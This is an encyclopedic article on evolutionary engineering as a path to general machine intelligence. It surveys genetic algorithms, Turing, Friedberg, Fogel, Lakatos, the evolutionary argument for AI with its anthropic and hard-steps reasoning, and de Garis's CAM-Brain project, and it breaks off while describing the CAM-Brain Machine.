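# Evolutionary engineering as a route to general machine intelligence

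## What evolutionary engineering is

Evolutionary engineering means building complex systems by breeding them rather than designing them directly. The engineer generates many candidate systems at random, tests them, discards the worse ones, makes altered copies of the better ones and repeats the cycle, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. A search procedure of this kind, modelled on natural selection, is called an evolutionary algorithm. Hugo de Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, defined evolutionary engineering as the art of using such algorithms to build complex systems.

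Engineers use such algorithms for many modest purposes, but a few researchers have wanted to use them to produce general machine intelligence, meaning a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) similarly hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". A program that beats every human at chess but does nothing else would not count as general machine intelligence. The definition concerns only what the machine can do, so it does not require a body, feelings or any resemblance to the brain.

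### One generation, worked by hand

A small example shows the whole procedure. The candidates are strings of six binary digits, the goal is a string of six 1s, and a string's score is the number of 1s it contains. The algorithm starts with a population of four random strings.

| Candidate | String | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 010010 | 2 |
| B | 110100 | 3 |
| C | 001011 | 3 |
| D | 000100 | 1 |

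The average score is 2.25. Selection comes next, and in its simplest form it keeps the best two strings, B and C, and drops the others. (Many algorithms select less harshly and give every candidate a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score, so that a weak string with one useful fragment sometimes gets through.)

Crossover then combines the parents by cutting both after the third digit and swapping the tails, so 110|100 and 001|011 give the children 110011, which scores 4, and 001100, which scores 2. Mutation then flips each digit of each child with a small probability, say one in six. Suppose it flips the third digit of the first child, giving 111011 with a score of 5, and the fourth digit of the second, giving 001000 with a score of 1. The two parents and the two children form the next generation. Their average score is 3, the best score has risen from 3 to 5, and the cycle starts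 again.

Mutation flips digits whether or not the change helps. One of the two flips helped and the other did harm, and the difference showed only in the scores. The best string now has one wrong digit, and a mutated copy of it has a chance of 1/6 × (5/6)⁵, or about one in fifteen, of flipping that digit and no other. Because the parent is kept alongside its copies, a failed attempt wastes only time.

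A computer could try all 64 strings of six binary digits, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of a hundred digits, and at that length the search succeeds only because it accumulates partial successes. This requires a score that gives credit for partly correct strings. If a string earned 1 point for being all 1s and 0 points otherwise, every wrong string would score the same, and the algorithm would be no better than guessing.

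In the example, the algorithm tests the string itself. In engineering, it varies a string or program, called the genome, and tests the working system built from it, called the phenotype, such as an electronic circuit or a neural network. The encoding is the rule that turns the genome into the phenotype, and the fitness function is the test whose score decides which candidates reproduce. A human engineer chooses the form of the genome, the encoding and the fitness function before evolution begins.

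### The families of method, and their main rival

Evolutionary algorithms differ mostly in what they vary. Genetic algorithms work on strings, as above, and usually rely on crossover as well as mutation. Evolution strategies work on a vector of numbers, which they perturb at random and then move towards the perturbations that scored well. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, typically by swapping pieces of code between them. Neuroevolution evolves the connection strengths of neural networks, their wiring, or both.

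These families overlap. *The Genesys System* describes a genetic algorithm that bred simulated ants to follow a crooked, broken trail of black squares across a white grid. The ants' controllers were either small neural networks or finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and a table of rules for moving between them. The first controllers were random, so the ants could sense and move but had no built-in ability to follow a trail. After 100 to 200 generations, a large fraction of the population was nearly perfect. The task gives partial credit at every step, since an ant that gets halfway along the trail scores higher than one that never leaves the start.

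The main rival is gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all of today's neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and a measure of error L says how far its output is from the desired one. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and the method moves every parameter a little way downhill:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here η is a small step size. For a network with a million parameters, a single backward calculation gives all million slopes and takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network. An evolutionary algorithm that runs the same network gets only one number, the score, and must find by trial which changes would raise it.

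Gradient descent has this advantage only when the error varies smoothly with the parameters, so that a slope exists. Evolution needs only a score, so it can work on objects for which there is no slope, such as the layout of a circuit or the text of a program.

### From Turing's child machine to de Garis

Turing came to the evolutionary analogy because programming a machine by hand looked too slow. He thought a machine would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to do well at his imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the full program, even if they discarded nothing.

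Turing's shortcut was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

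Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure them faster. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

The second reason is more promising, but it holds only as far as the experimenter understands the machine. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He thought this would apply most strongly late in the machine's education, which leaves the experimenter some insight into the simple child machine at the start. Turing also observed that a pupil who learns only through rewards and punishments can receive no more information than the number of rewards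 and punishments given. He was writing about teaching, but a fitness score similarly conveys about as little information.

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried a much blinder method in 1957 and published it the following year. At IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, he used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer named Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner", as The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported. The procedure tried many programs and then, for each location in the program, favoured the instruction that had most often been present in successful runs. It was more a forerunner of the evolutionary algorithm than an example of one, because it kept a tally for each instruction and had no population of competing programs. But Friedberg's motive was the one evolutionary engineers have given ever since. He argued that people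 must either reduce an activity such as translation to a science so exact that they can tell a machine how to do it, or build a machine that does not need to be told.

Friedberg claimed only limited success. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) put the number of errors before the first successful trial at several hundred thousand, on one of the simplest tasks he could imagine. The same paper pointed out that a task with two such parts takes far longer if the machine scores a success only when both parts are right at once. If each part takes 300,000 trials on average, the expected number of trials is then 300,000 × 300,000, or 90 billion, compared with 600,000 if the machine can score the parts separately. The paper estimated that the compound task would take perhaps a million computer hours.

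Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, found by experiment the same lesson, that it helped to partition a problem and deal with the parts in order of difficulty. They also compared their machine with versions that lacked the scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions could aid learning. This was a weak test, because a machine without scoring makes no use of its own results. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first man to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

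*Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) describes a full cycle of mutation and selection aimed at intelligence. The three engineers held that intelligent behaviour consists of predicting one's environment and turning each prediction into a suitable response, so they set finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They randomly mutated a machine to produce an offspring, tested both parent and offspring on the sequence so far, and made the higher scorer the next parent.

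A mutation that adds a state can make it possible for such a machine to predict better. A machine with one state can predict the sequence 010101… perfectly, because each symbol depends only on the one before it. In 011011011…, a 1 is sometimes followed by another 1 and sometimes by a 0, so a one-state machine can be right at most two times in three. A machine with a second state, used to record which 1 it has just read, can be right every time. The added state helps only once the machine's rules also lead into it and produce the right output there.

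The group expanded the work into a book, *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1966), and the method became known as evolutionary programming. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later wrote that its inventors first offered it as an alternative way to generate artificial intelligence. The experiments were far more limited than that aim. Predicting symbols from a small alphabet is a fair test of the principle, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform in an environment as rich as the one people live in.

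The phrase "evolutionary engineering" dates from the 1990s. In *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*, De Garis (1995) used it to mean building complex structures and dynamics by evolutionary methods, and applied it to his project of growing an artificial brain inside special-purpose hardware. A year later he argued that some systems are too complex for anyone to design but may still be buildable, because selection requires only a measure of how well a system performs, not an understanding of how it works. He conceded that this "may not be good science, because its products tend to be black boxes".

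De Garis and Turing differ in how they would speed up evolution. Turing's experimenter outpaces nature by understanding what went wrong and choosing the next change accordingly. De Garis recommended evolution specifically for systems that nobody understands, where the experimenter can't do this, so he relied on very fast hardware instead.

### What would make it a credible research programme

Hopes of this kind are hard to refute. When an evolved system disappoints, its builders can blame the encoding, the fitness function, the population size or the computer's speed, and any of these explanations may be correct. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos addressed the general problem in *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), arguing that we should judge whole research programmes rather than single hypotheses. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members will not give up, surrounded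 by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results go wrong. He saw nothing disreputable in these adjustments. Newton's followers made them constantly, and every programme Lakatos admired had unsolved anomalies.

Lakatos distinguished programmes by what their adjustments lead to. In a progressive programme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, each new theory must predict novel facts that its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions must turn out to be true. Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would reappear seventy-two years later, and it did. A degenerating programme only accommodates what is already known. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose early predictions he thought bold but false, and whose later theorists explained each failure after the event.

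The test is lenient. Lakatos held that young programmes may take decades to start making progress, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, provided its record stays public. The test can therefore show that a programme is doing poorly at a given time, but it can't settle whether the programme will ultimately fail.

Lakatos's test has to be adapted for engineering, because engineers build things and may not predict any facts. Lakatos had already applied it outside empirical science, to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained that Carnap's programme kept solving problems, but increasingly ones it had created itself, and that it drifted from the question of how facts support scientific theories towards technical papers about drawing coloured balls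 from an urn. An engineering programme can drift in the same way. A group that sets out to evolve a mind and ends up refining mutation operators on standard test problems may publish steadily without getting any nearer to its goal.

The hard core of evolutionary engineering is the claim that variation and selection can produce general machine intelligence with a feasible amount of computation. The encodings, fitness functions and machines make up its protective belt. The programme can be judged by three questions, as a programme in physics is judged by its novel predictions.

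In a healthy programme, results build on one another. A component evolved in one experiment serves as a part in the next, and an encoding that helps on one task helps on others that its designers did not have in mind. Friedberg's machine failed by this standard, because being able to learn two simple tasks brought it hardly any closer to learning their combination.

The digit strings show how widely the benefit of more computing power can vary. When only the complete string scores a point, each extra digit doubles the expected search, so doubling the computing power adds only one digit. When every correct digit scores, doubling the computing power allows a string almost twice as long. "It needs a faster computer" is therefore a prediction if someone states beforehand how much improvement a given increase will bring and then measures it. Without such a figure, it is the kind of excuse that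 Lakatos found in degenerating programmes.

One test of an evolutionary method is whether it outperforms other methods given the same resources. Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if competing research programmes did not also make it. The engineering counterpart is to compare the method with gradient descent, hand design and, at a minimum, random guessing. The comparison has to count the resources used to test every discarded candidate, as well as the human labour that went into the encoding and the fitness function.

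## The argument from natural evolution

Natural selection, an unguided process, has produced general intelligence at least once, in humans. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who can apply knowledge to the problem, should be able to produce it too. This evolutionary argument for machine intelligence gives evolutionary engineering much of its intuitive appeal, but most versions of it provide no reason to evolve machines rather than design them.

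The roboticist Hans Moravec was using the argument by the 1970s. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared intelligence with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He thought that nature's several examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, drew a "loose parallel" between machines and the stages of animal evolution. He ranked industrial machinery without computers alongside single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day alongside the simpler invertebrates, and he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power to bring machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. (He later forecast, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that cheap machines would have the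 hardware for human-level performance in the 2020s.)

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) criticized the first of these papers within weeks. It argued that there was no guarantee that the ideas then current in artificial intelligence would suffice even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. It also argued that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. The analogy with flight can't settle this disagreement, because birds prove that flight is possible, but watching them doesn't necessarily teach people how to build a wing.

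In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more compact form, which *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical and non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long. The conclusion is that people probably will be able to do so. The conclusion follows from the premises, and few scientists would dispute the first premise. The second combines two claims, one about how hard the task was for evolution and one about how engineers compare with evolution.

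### Two arguments from one fact

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom separated these claims and found that the argument takes two forms, depending on whether the engineers copy evolution's method.

| Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|
| Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
| If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. | If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes. |
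| If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in our ancestry. |
| If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long. | |
| So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | So evolutionary algorithms will, before long, produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence. |

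In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution serves only as evidence of how hard the problem is. If a blind search found a design for intelligence, workable designs can't be too rare or too well hidden. A cleverer search should then find one too, whether by gradient descent, hand design or a method nobody has invented yet. The argument therefore gives no more reason to evolve a machine than to train or design one.

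The argument from evolutionary algorithms concludes that the evolutionary method itself would produce general machine intelligence, but it requires the premise that enough computing power will be available. This premise is doubtful, because Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computer power, would not be enough for a straightforward repetition of evolution.

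The corresponding premise in the argument from problem difficulty is vaguer, and therefore harder to refute. It depends on a view of how good engineers are, and Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that evidence for that view has to come from outside the argument. They added that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the argument, since engineers that good could solve even problems that evolution had not solved.

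Some evidence supports moderate optimism. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution to create but relatively easy for an industrial civilisation. People can plan, use theory and develop things whose intermediate stages are useless, whereas natural selection can only build on nearby improvements. Shulman therefore treated the difficulty for evolution as an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers, while allowing that the engineers' advantage may vary from one problem to another. The examples do not show whether engineers have a large advantage in creating intelligence.

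### What every evolved observer would find

Both arguments also assume that human intelligence was not very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom described two possible universes to show why this isn't obvious, even though human intelligence evolved on the only planet anyone has been able to examine closely.

In the Non-hard Intelligence scenario, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and evolution can find them easily. A smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the Hard Intelligence scenario, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level intelligence, and only by extraordinary luck.

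The inhabitants of both universes would find that evolution had produced them. In the Hard universe, the planets where evolution failed have nobody to record the failures. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that occurs because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. *Observer selection effects*, a text from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an intelligent species that owes its existence to a stabilising moon, a giant planet that deflects comets, an unlikely chemical accident and a long list of improbable evolutionary steps. Every intelligent species could have a history like this, even if such histories were rare.

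Shulman compared intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to navigate. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to see it on a randomly chosen inhabited planet, so its presence on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because intelligent creatures will see intelligence on their own planet however hard it is to evolve.

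If Hard Intelligence is true, a computer that faithfully simulated the whole history of life on Earth from a different random seed would almost certainly produce no intelligent creatures. Evolutionary engineers would have to repeat the simulation on the order of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times to expect one success.

### Reasoning from the fact that one exists

Philosophers disagree about the rule for deciding how much people can learn from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrated the two leading candidates with a puzzle they called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each in a separate numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

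The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, meaning the set of observers among whom you count yourself. Suppose that the class contains everyone God creates. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally probable. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, your chance of being there was only 10 in 1,000. Bayes's rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicted the evidence, then gives:

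P(heads) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Before you see your room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times more probable than heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who might be you. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor, so the two factors cancel.

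| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same difference appears when the two possibilities are Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever scenario is true. The observation therefore favours neither scenario, and someone who initially thought them equally probable should still think so.

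Under SIA, the observation is almost decisive. Non-hard Intelligence yields about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so its odds against Hard Intelligence rise by the same factor. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶.

Other observations count against the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, which SIA alone would make most probable. If intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few observers would be on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no earlier intelligent species. If it were common and could spread between stars, another species might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under SIA, intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per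 solar system, but the probability that it is as rare as something like one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is negligible.

This is a strong conclusion to reach about biology without studying any organisms. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it exists. Some philosophers accept this implication, but anyone who finds it absurd has to base the evolutionary argument on SSA and on details of Earth's history that the selection effect did not guarantee.

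### Clever animals on separate branches

Intelligence must have evolved at least once among the ancestors of any observer, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that anything similar evolved on other branches of the tree of life. If complex behaviour has evolved repeatedly in separate lineages, a process known as convergent evolution, it probably wasn't an extraordinary accident.

The octopus is the best case. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last ancestor that humans share with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and their relatives separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of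 food out of a tube, without training. Elephants separated about 100 million years ago, and a review of their tool use, number sense and behaviour in front of mirrors judged elephants comparable to non-human great apes.

Octopuses are stronger evidence than elephants. The ancestor we share with elephants was already a mammal, so much less had to evolve separately in their lineage. The octopus lineage started from the worm, so nearly all the evolution from a simple nervous system to complex learning happened independently of ours.

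SSA can quantify the evidence from such cases. Suppose one theory predicts a certain trait on 1% of the planets that have observers, and a rival theory predicts it on all of them. Finding the trait on Earth, outside the human line, multiplies the odds of the rival theory relative to the first by a hundred. Each convergent trait removes a possible reason why intelligence might have been hard to evolve, which lowers the total probability that it was hard.

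The evidence could still mislead in three main ways. One is that octopus or crow intelligence may depend on algorithms that do not scale up, even if their results resemble those of human intelligence. Chess programs, for example, beat every human at chess, but nobody can extend their methods to the rest of human thought.

Shared ancestry is another problem. The worm from which octopuses, crows and humans descend already had neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom described as having evolved only once, and it may have had some less visible feature that later made large brains possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, with very different anatomies, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and certain regulatory genes that the shared ancestor already had. If the worm's nervous system arose through extraordinary luck, all three lineages benefited from it, so counting them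 separately proves little.

Finally, no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. This is weak evidence either way about how difficult the last step is, because the first species to arrive may prevent others from following. Humans became the dominant tool-users and drove many large animals to extinction. If the first species to reach this level usually does the same, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even when intelligence evolves easily.

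Shulman listed three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the worm onwards, there may be a hard step between clever animals and humans, or the worm's brain architecture may have evolved by luck. The last would be relatively good news for engineers, since they can dissect and copy existing neurons. A hard step between crows and humans would be much worse, because that is the part of the problem they most need to solve themselves.

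### Counting hard steps

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans took nearly five billion years to appear, about half the Sun's main lifetime of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the two periods should be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear fuel. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it typically took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred to think that it typically takes far longer, and that we are a rare exception. He showed that in such exceptions, intelligence tends to appear late in the time its star allows.

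The mathematics is short. Call a step hard if it has a small, constant chance λ per year of happening, so small that the step would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. The chance that it happens within a time t is then about λt. For n hard steps that must occur in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is approximately:

P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that succeed within their habitable lifetime T. The fraction of them that have finished by time t is P(t)/P(T), in which the λs cancel:

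P(t)/P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The average finishing time is n/(n+1) of the habitable lifetime T. The steps are evenly spaced on average, with gaps of T/(n+1), and the average time left after the last step is the same.

The economist Robin Hanson explained this with an analogy, which Shulman and Bostrom quoted. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. In one successful attempt, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. These times are almost the same, although the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third, because anyone who spent ten hours on a lock would have failed. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

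Carter's original figures put humanity about halfway through the available time, which fits a single hard step. Later climate models suggested that the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in only about a billion years, so Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to between four and eight hard steps. He favoured five, or six if life began on Mars, which he thought very plausible. On the newer figures, humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime, and the formula gives the following values.

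| Number of hard steps | Average finishing time, as a share of the habitable lifetime | Share of successful planets that finish within the first 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |
| 7 | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% |

Hanson obtained the 21% figure for seven steps. The table rules out histories with dozens or hundreds of hard steps, but it barely distinguishes between small numbers of steps. For example, arriving at the 80% mark is only about twice as probable with four hard steps as with one.

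The model also suggests that few of the hard steps are recent. If there were six and the last came with humans, the other five fell at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that one of those five fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 5 × 6/4,500, or less than 1%. This should encourage anyone who thinks that most of the difficulty of evolving intelligence came late, although one hard step could still have come then.

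The model's major limitation is that, because the λs cancel, the timing carries information about how many hard steps there were but almost no information about how hard each one was. Three steps with a one-in-100 chance each would leave the same record as three with a one-in-10³⁰⁰ chance each. Shulman and Bostrom therefore accepted that, under SSA, the data are consistent with evolution being exceedingly hard, even though the data rule out many of the particular ways it might have been hard.

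The model also fits poorly with the fact that we orbit a yellow star. Because the chance of success grows as Tⁿ, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete six hard steps. Stars smaller than the Sun last longer and are far more numerous, so under the model most observers should live near one of them. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that this makes our orbiting a yellow star unlikely, unless planets that always keep the same face towards their star are uninhabitable. Planets close to small stars tend to do this.

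### A history without hard steps

Earth scientists had written little about Carter's argument before Mills, Macalady and colleagues challenged its starting assumptions in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They examined the five hard steps proposed most often in earlier work: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

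Mills and colleagues gave other explanations for this apparent uniqueness. Earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their light-harvesting structures over a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired similar structures independently, only about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived and died a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to make an innovation may have occupied the available niche or changed the environment, so that no other lineage could repeat it. The first photosynthesisers filled the air with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

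Carter wrote that he could hardly think of a reason why humans would have taken so long to evolve, but Mills and colleagues replied that geology suggests several. For example, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently in a place, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, however quickly brains might have evolved. On this account, each major innovation could evolve only once the environment permitted it, and then did so without extraordinary luck.

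If this is right, it helps the evolutionary argument, because people who build machines do not have to wait for a suitable atmosphere. But Mills and colleagues claimed only to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it. Their work removes a reason to believe that evolution was hard, but it does not show that evolution was easy.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a blog post responding to the preprint, Hanson granted that any single innovation might have waited for the right conditions. He objected that the new account doesn't explain why the gaps between the major innovations are similar to one another and to the billion years that remain, as the hard-steps model predicts. He also argued that the apparent absence of civilisations elsewhere requires something enormously improbable, and that if it does not lie in our past, it must lie in a planet's starting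 conditions or in our future.

His point about spacing has some force, because Mills and colleagues themselves calculated that the gaps between their five candidates average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of about three. But earlier writers, including Hanson, had proposed even spacing as a criterion for choosing candidates. A list compiled partly this way will tend to look evenly spaced whether or not the model is true.

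Andrew Watson, an Earth-system scientist who had worked on the model for years, offered a compromise. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, kept the hard steps but added periods after them during which the next step could not yet occur. If these delays total Δ, the average finishing time becomes:

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

The original formula gives four hard steps for a habitable lifetime of 5.7 billion years, or between two and three with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson's preferred candidates were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes, followed by the emergence of humans.

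The last of these matters most for machine intelligence. Watson counted the combination of traits that separates humans from their close relatives as an unlikely step, because he saw nothing fundamental that would have prevented a technological species from appearing at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues took nearly the opposite view, citing evidence that tool use, problem-solving and the other components of human intelligence all have precursors in other animals. They also suggested that several early human species may have been equally capable before one displaced the rest.

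Both sides expect telescope observations to help settle their disagreement. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on old Earth-like planets, whereas on Watson's view they should be very rare. These observations would test whether photosynthesis was a hard step, but they would provide much less evidence about the step from clever animals to people, which an engineer would most like to know about.

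### Possibility, method and date

Human brains exist, and a natural process assembled them, so general intelligence is possible in a physical system. The selection effect does not weaken this conclusion, which holds even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The further claim that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve has strong support under SIA and moderate support under SSA, mainly from the octopus and similar examples.

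Neither the fact that intelligence evolved nor the possibility that it evolves often shows that engineers should use evolution to build it. Even if intelligence evolves on most planets with life, evolution on each planet has an entire biosphere and billions of years to work with, while an evolutionary engineer has only a computer. Aircraft designers achieved flight, which birds had shown to be possible, without using an evolutionary process.

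The argument's evolutionary premise also does not show when machine intelligence will arrive. Darwin's readers in the nineteenth century already had this premise, and it would have given them as much reason as it gives us to think that machine intelligence was possible. Each version of the argument relies on a separate premise about engineers or computers to conclude that machine intelligence will arrive "before long", so defending that claim requires studying engineers and computers.

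## The CAM-Brain project, 1993 to 2001

Hugo de Garis's CAM-Brain project at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, Japan, was the fullest attempt to build an artificial brain by evolutionary engineering. In 1993 he set out to build a brain of a billion artificial neurons by 2001, though he did not promise human intelligence by then. The first brain was to control a robot kitten. Bashor reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999) that de Garis would count it a success if the kitten kept an average person amused for half an hour.

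The project grew out of de Garis's doctoral work on Lizzy, a simulated four-legged creature. He evolved a separate small neural network for each of Lizzy's behaviours, such as walking straight, turning and pecking at food, and others to detect prey, mates and predators. He recalled that he had succeeded in evolving nearly every network he tried, but each one he added made Lizzy move more slowly on his Macintosh. A brain would need many thousands of these networks, which he called modules, so he looked for hardware that could evolve and run them quickly.

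He based his argument for evolving systems that nobody could design on a principle he called "complexity independence". Under this principle, the internal complexity of an evolving system doesn't matter as long as its fitness score keeps rising. He applied it even to a brain with billions of neurons.

Complexity independence lets an engineer ignore the inside of a system as long as its scores keep rising, but whether they keep rising depends partly on what is inside. If every small change to a tangled circuit wrecks it, the scores stop improving. The principle therefore does not guarantee that a large system will evolve successfully.

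De Garis was also optimistic because each neuron in a three-dimensional network could have hundreds of synapses, the contacts through which signals pass, so losing one would barely change the circuit's behaviour. In an early test, he doubled the space available to two neurons, and the number of synapses roughly doubled too. This showed that the branches had room to grow, but the test scored only the number of synapses, not whether the circuit did anything useful.

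### Growing and testing a circuit

"CAM" stood for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together, each according to a fixed rule based only on its own state and its neighbours'. De Garis first wrote such rules by hand, 11,000 of them for a flat grid and more than 140,000 for a three-dimensional one. His group later replaced them with a much simpler model that would fit on the chips of the time, and Genobyte, a company in Boulder, Colorado, built the CAM-Brain Machine to run it.

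*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) described how the machine evolves one module. The module occupies a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or 13,824 cells. Its genome is a string of 91,008 bits, most of which are growth instructions, with six bits for each cell.

The cube starts out blank except for scattered neurons. Each neuron sends growth signals into the neighbouring cells and turns them into dendrites, which carry signals towards the neuron, or axons, which carry signals away from it. When a growth signal reaches a new cell, that cell's six digits determine whether the branch continues straight, turns, splits or stops. The branches form a dense tangle connecting several hundred neurons. The genome specifies how the network grows rather than listing its connections.

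Signals then pass through the finished network, where each connection carries a 1 or a 0 at each tick of the clock. A neuron has five inputs. Some add to a running total and others subtract from it, and the neuron fires a 1 when the total passes a threshold. The group admitted that one-bit signals were a "rather severe" restriction, but the available chips had no room for more.

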